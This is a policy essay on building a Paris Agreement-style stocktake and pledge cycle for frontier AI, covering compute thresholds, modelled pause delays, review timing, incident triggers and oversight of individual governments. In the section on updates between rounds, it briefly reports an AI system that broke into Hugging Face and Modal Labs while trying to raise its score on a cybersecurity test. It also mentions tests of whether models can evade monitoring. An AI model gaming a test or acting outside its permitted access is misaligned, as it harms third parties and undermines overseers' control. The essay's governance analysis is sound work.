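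AI developers have stopped looking for a single number. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan would track loss, a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A stocktake would probably have to publish several indicators like these. Governments would then have no single figure equivalent to the emissions gap, and each could point to whichever indicator had improved.

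### How an unchanged threshold loosens

Suppose a government promises independent tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers become three times as efficient at training each year, the rate Anthropic uses in its example of normal progress. If a model with certain abilities takes C FLOP to train today, a model with the same abilities will take C/3ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the pledge begins.

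| Time since the pledge | FLOP needed for the same abilities | Covered by the pledge? | Threshold that would be as strict as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 9 months | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | No | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 years | 8.2 × 10²³ | No | 4.1 × 10²³ |

Within nine months a developer can train a model with these abilities without any test, even though the government's pledge has not changed. This drift also makes progression hard to judge. After a year the government could halve its threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and present this as a stronger pledge, but the threshold would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to be as strict as it was at the start.

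On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. When Anthropic backed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, it called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June it has recommended 10²⁵, a tenfold reduction about nine months after California passed the law in September 2025. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a reduction that large would correspond to about two years of progress. Either efficiency has risen faster than that or the original threshold was already too high.

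McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation somewhat more credible.

More efficient training also makes checking harder. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that many proposed agreements rely on governments monitoring large clusters of chips, but smaller clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. According to a reply to the post, McCandlish spoke of most models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

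Governments could write the adjustment into the pledge, so that the threshold falls by two-thirds a year unless they decide otherwise. This formula can correct for efficiency, but the right speed also depends on whether models with today's abilities are still dangerous, which people have to reassess. If such a model can still do serious harm in 2031, a small company that trains one then should have to test it. Testing would be a waste of time if software companies have by then fixed the flaws that the model could exploit.

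### Converting a pledge into its effect

Climate Action Tracker converts NDCs into degrees of warming, so readers can see how little some promises add. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has started to convert AI promises into days.

Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the forecasters' model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of a 42-day delay. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher.

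Amodei has also proposed waiting 60 to 90 days between finishing a much more capable model and using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The group has also modelled these measures and the cap on research computing.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
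| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies again with each new model. Its effect is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Their results are close to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both come from the same model.

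That model forecasts events that have never happened, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The group also argues for a much longer slowdown than Anthropic has offered, so other forecasters should repeat the exercise before a stocktake relies on it.

A figure in days also leaves out what a developer does with the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If the extra security prevents one theft of the weights, it could matter far more than three days. Amodei also called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can set one company back considerably and barely slow the field, much as a small country can make painful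 emissions cuts that hardly affect global warming.

### How old the evidence would be

The first Paris cycle took more than three years to turn evidence into pledges. The last column applies the same intervals to an imaginary AI stocktake that opened in October 2025.

| Step | First Paris cycle | Time since the start | AI stocktake at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of evidence opens | November 2021 | – | October 2025 |
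| Parties agree on the outcome | December 2023 | 25 months | November 2027 |
| New pledges due | February 2025 | 39 months | January 2029 |
| Main target year | 2035 | 13–14 years | 2039 |

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The imaginary stocktake would now be about halfway to its outcome, and its earliest evidence would describe agents that failed at least 39 out of 40 projects.

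Pretraining loss gives a rough idea of how fast the cycle should run. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.11 would take five years at the earlier rate, the length of a Paris cycle, but about eight and a half months at the later one.

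The comparison suggests that a five-yearly AI review would now miss about seven times as much change between rounds as it would have at the earlier rate. This is only a rough guide, because the data come from one developer and an equal fall in loss does not always bring an equal gain in ability.

### A nine-month cycle

The following timetable is only an illustration. It keeps the phases of the global stocktake and fits them into 39 weeks.

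| Phase | First Paris cycle | Illustrative AI cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Information collection | 19 months | Weeks 1–5 |
| Technical assessment | 15 months, partly overlapping | Weeks 6–18 |
| Consideration of outputs | About 6 months, partly overlapping | Weeks 19–22 |
| Writing new pledges | 14 months | Weeks 23–31 |
| Putting the pledges into effect | No fixed period | Weeks 32–39 |

In the first five weeks, governments would fill in a standard form for each frontier developer on their territory. The form would list the models trained or used inside the company, the tests done on them, any serious incidents and the safeguards in place.

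Experts would then have 13 weeks to check the forms and write their findings. The UN's scientific panel produced its first report in about that time, but that report mostly summarised existing research. To examine new models as well, the experts would need permanent staff who already had access to the companies.

Ministers would get four weeks, which is far too little time to negotiate anything like the 196 paragraphs agreed in Dubai. Four weeks could be enough if the experts made a handful of specific recommendations, such as a new compute threshold, and ministers only had to accept, change or reject each one. Governments would then have nine weeks to submit new pledges, with a written answer to every recommendation. Regulators and developers would have the last eight weeks to carry out the pledges.

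Even on this schedule, the evidence would be six months old when the pledges were due. Developers would probably have released at least one stronger model by then.

A cycle this fast would exclude many countries. By COP30, nine months after the February 2025 deadline, 72 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had not submitted a new NDC. On a nine-month cycle, they would have missed a whole round. Governments could limit the full cycle to states that host frontier developers and ask the others to report every second or third round. But countries that use the models but have no say in how companies build them would then have less say in the review.

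Such a short cycle would also weaken scrutiny. Few parliaments can pass a law in nine weeks, so governments would tend to promise only what officials can do under existing powers. Reviewers could not wait for a long laboratory trial, and campaigners and small delegations would have little time to read the findings before ministers met. A government that knows the next round is nine months away may also invest less in testing, because other governments could respond to that investment by asking more of it in the next round (the hold-up problem).

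A slower cycle would let the parties consider their pledges more carefully, and they could make urgent updates between rounds. A full review every 18 months, for instance, would be reasonable if the rules for those updates worked well.

### Updates between rounds

The Glasgow request for early updates got a poor response partly because nothing in particular prompted governments to act. AI incidents provide clearer reasons to act. In the summer of 2026, an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI acted without waiting for a scheduled review, but it also decided for itself whether to pause and for how long.

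Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. An agreement could provide this by listing in advance the events that require an off-cycle update:

- a serious incident, such as a model breaking into another company's systems
- a model reaching a capability that its developer's framework calls critical, as OpenAI's Astra did
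- an indicator passing an agreed value, such as a log-perplexity of 0.70, around which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities
- evidence that developers can reach the abilities a threshold was meant to cover with half the compute.

After such an event, every government with a frontier developer might have 30 days to submit a stronger pledge or explain why its existing one was enough.

Someone has to decide whether a trigger has occurred, and the answer is not always clear. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own warning threshold. An expert body should probably decide, since a developer would have a reason to find that its model was just below the threshold.

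Triggers could also discourage honest reporting. If reporting an incident brought new duties only for the country that reported it, its developers and officials would have a reason to describe the incident as minor. The duty to respond should therefore apply to every government with a frontier developer, wherever the incident happened. It would also help to let governments tighten a pledge at any time but loosen it only in a scheduled round, after the experts had reviewed the evidence.

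### What belongs in the floor

A pledge cycle for frontier AI needs binding minimum requirements because one careless developer can do so much damage. Amodei's proposals for legislation, which Lifland quotes, would make a reasonable first draft of them. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.

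These duties begin with training, so they would also cover models that a company never releases. Lifland supports the first three proposals. He agrees that governments should be able to block a model but expects disputes over that power, because nobody can yet measure the risks precisely enough to settle them.

Most of the floor concerns procedures, so it would go out of date more slowly than a list of dangerous abilities. The definition of a frontier model would still need updating, which the parties could do through something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

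They should be careful about how they set each new floor. If it rose each time to match what most governments had pledged, governments would have a reason to pledge less, which is the ratchet effect again. If experts instead recommended the level based on the risk, a government would gain much less by pledging less.

### Reviewing governments one by one

A collective finding about frontier AI would in practice be about two or three governments, so those governments might prefer a review that at least distinguished between them.

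Arms control bodies have more experience reviewing individual states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not secretly building nuclear weapons, inspects facilities and reports to a 35-member board. Wasil and colleagues explain that the board can refer a state to the UN Security Council and that it reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban carries out routine inspections and investigates accusations. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

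Inspectors can miss things. An opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear programme in 2002, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections followed. An AI review would therefore benefit from a protected way for company employees to report problems.

Secrecy would be the hardest part to settle. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. This arrangement worked reasonably well for one company that had agreed to the assessment. In a stocktake between rivals, the United States would have to either trust a conclusion about a Chinese developer without seeing the evidence, or let inspectors from both countries see it and accept that some of it might leak. The United States once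 rejected a plan for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly because it worried about companies' confidential information.

Reviewers would also need permission to say whether a pledge was adequate, which the Paris Agreement's expert reviewers are not allowed to do. They could start with the simpler question of whether a pledge meets the floor and the latest expert recommendations. Governments might respond by pledging more cautiously, but in the simulation by Sælen and colleagues, reviews of individual countries increased trust more than the collective stocktake did.

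### If no new pledge arrives

Under the Paris Agreement, a government that misses a deadline stays bound by its last NDC. This works reasonably well for an emissions target in tonnes, which is as strict in its fifth year as in its first. With a compute threshold, the same rule would reward delay, because the old pledge becomes less strict over time.

Suppose a government with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses two nine-month rounds in a row. With efficiency tripling each year, an equally strict threshold after those 18 months would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agreement could handle the missing pledge in several ways.

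| Default | Threshold after 18 months | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The old pledge continues unchanged | 10²⁶ FLOP | The government gains by being late |
| The old pledge continues, adjusted for efficiency | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Experts have to agree on the rate |
| The experts' latest recommendation applies | Whatever they recommend | Governments may see it as a loss of sovereignty |
| The pledge lapses | None, apart from the floor | Same risk as a fixed-term agreement |

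Adjusting the old pledge is probably the easiest option for a government to accept, since it would only be keeping a promise it had already made. Applying the experts' recommendation would give the government a stronger reason to submit on time, and might suit one that had missed several rounds.

Neither default would stop a government from submitting a weak pledge just before the deadline. To prevent that, the agreement would have to measure progression against the adjusted threshold. In this example, a pledge of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then fail the rule, even though it is half the government's old threshold.
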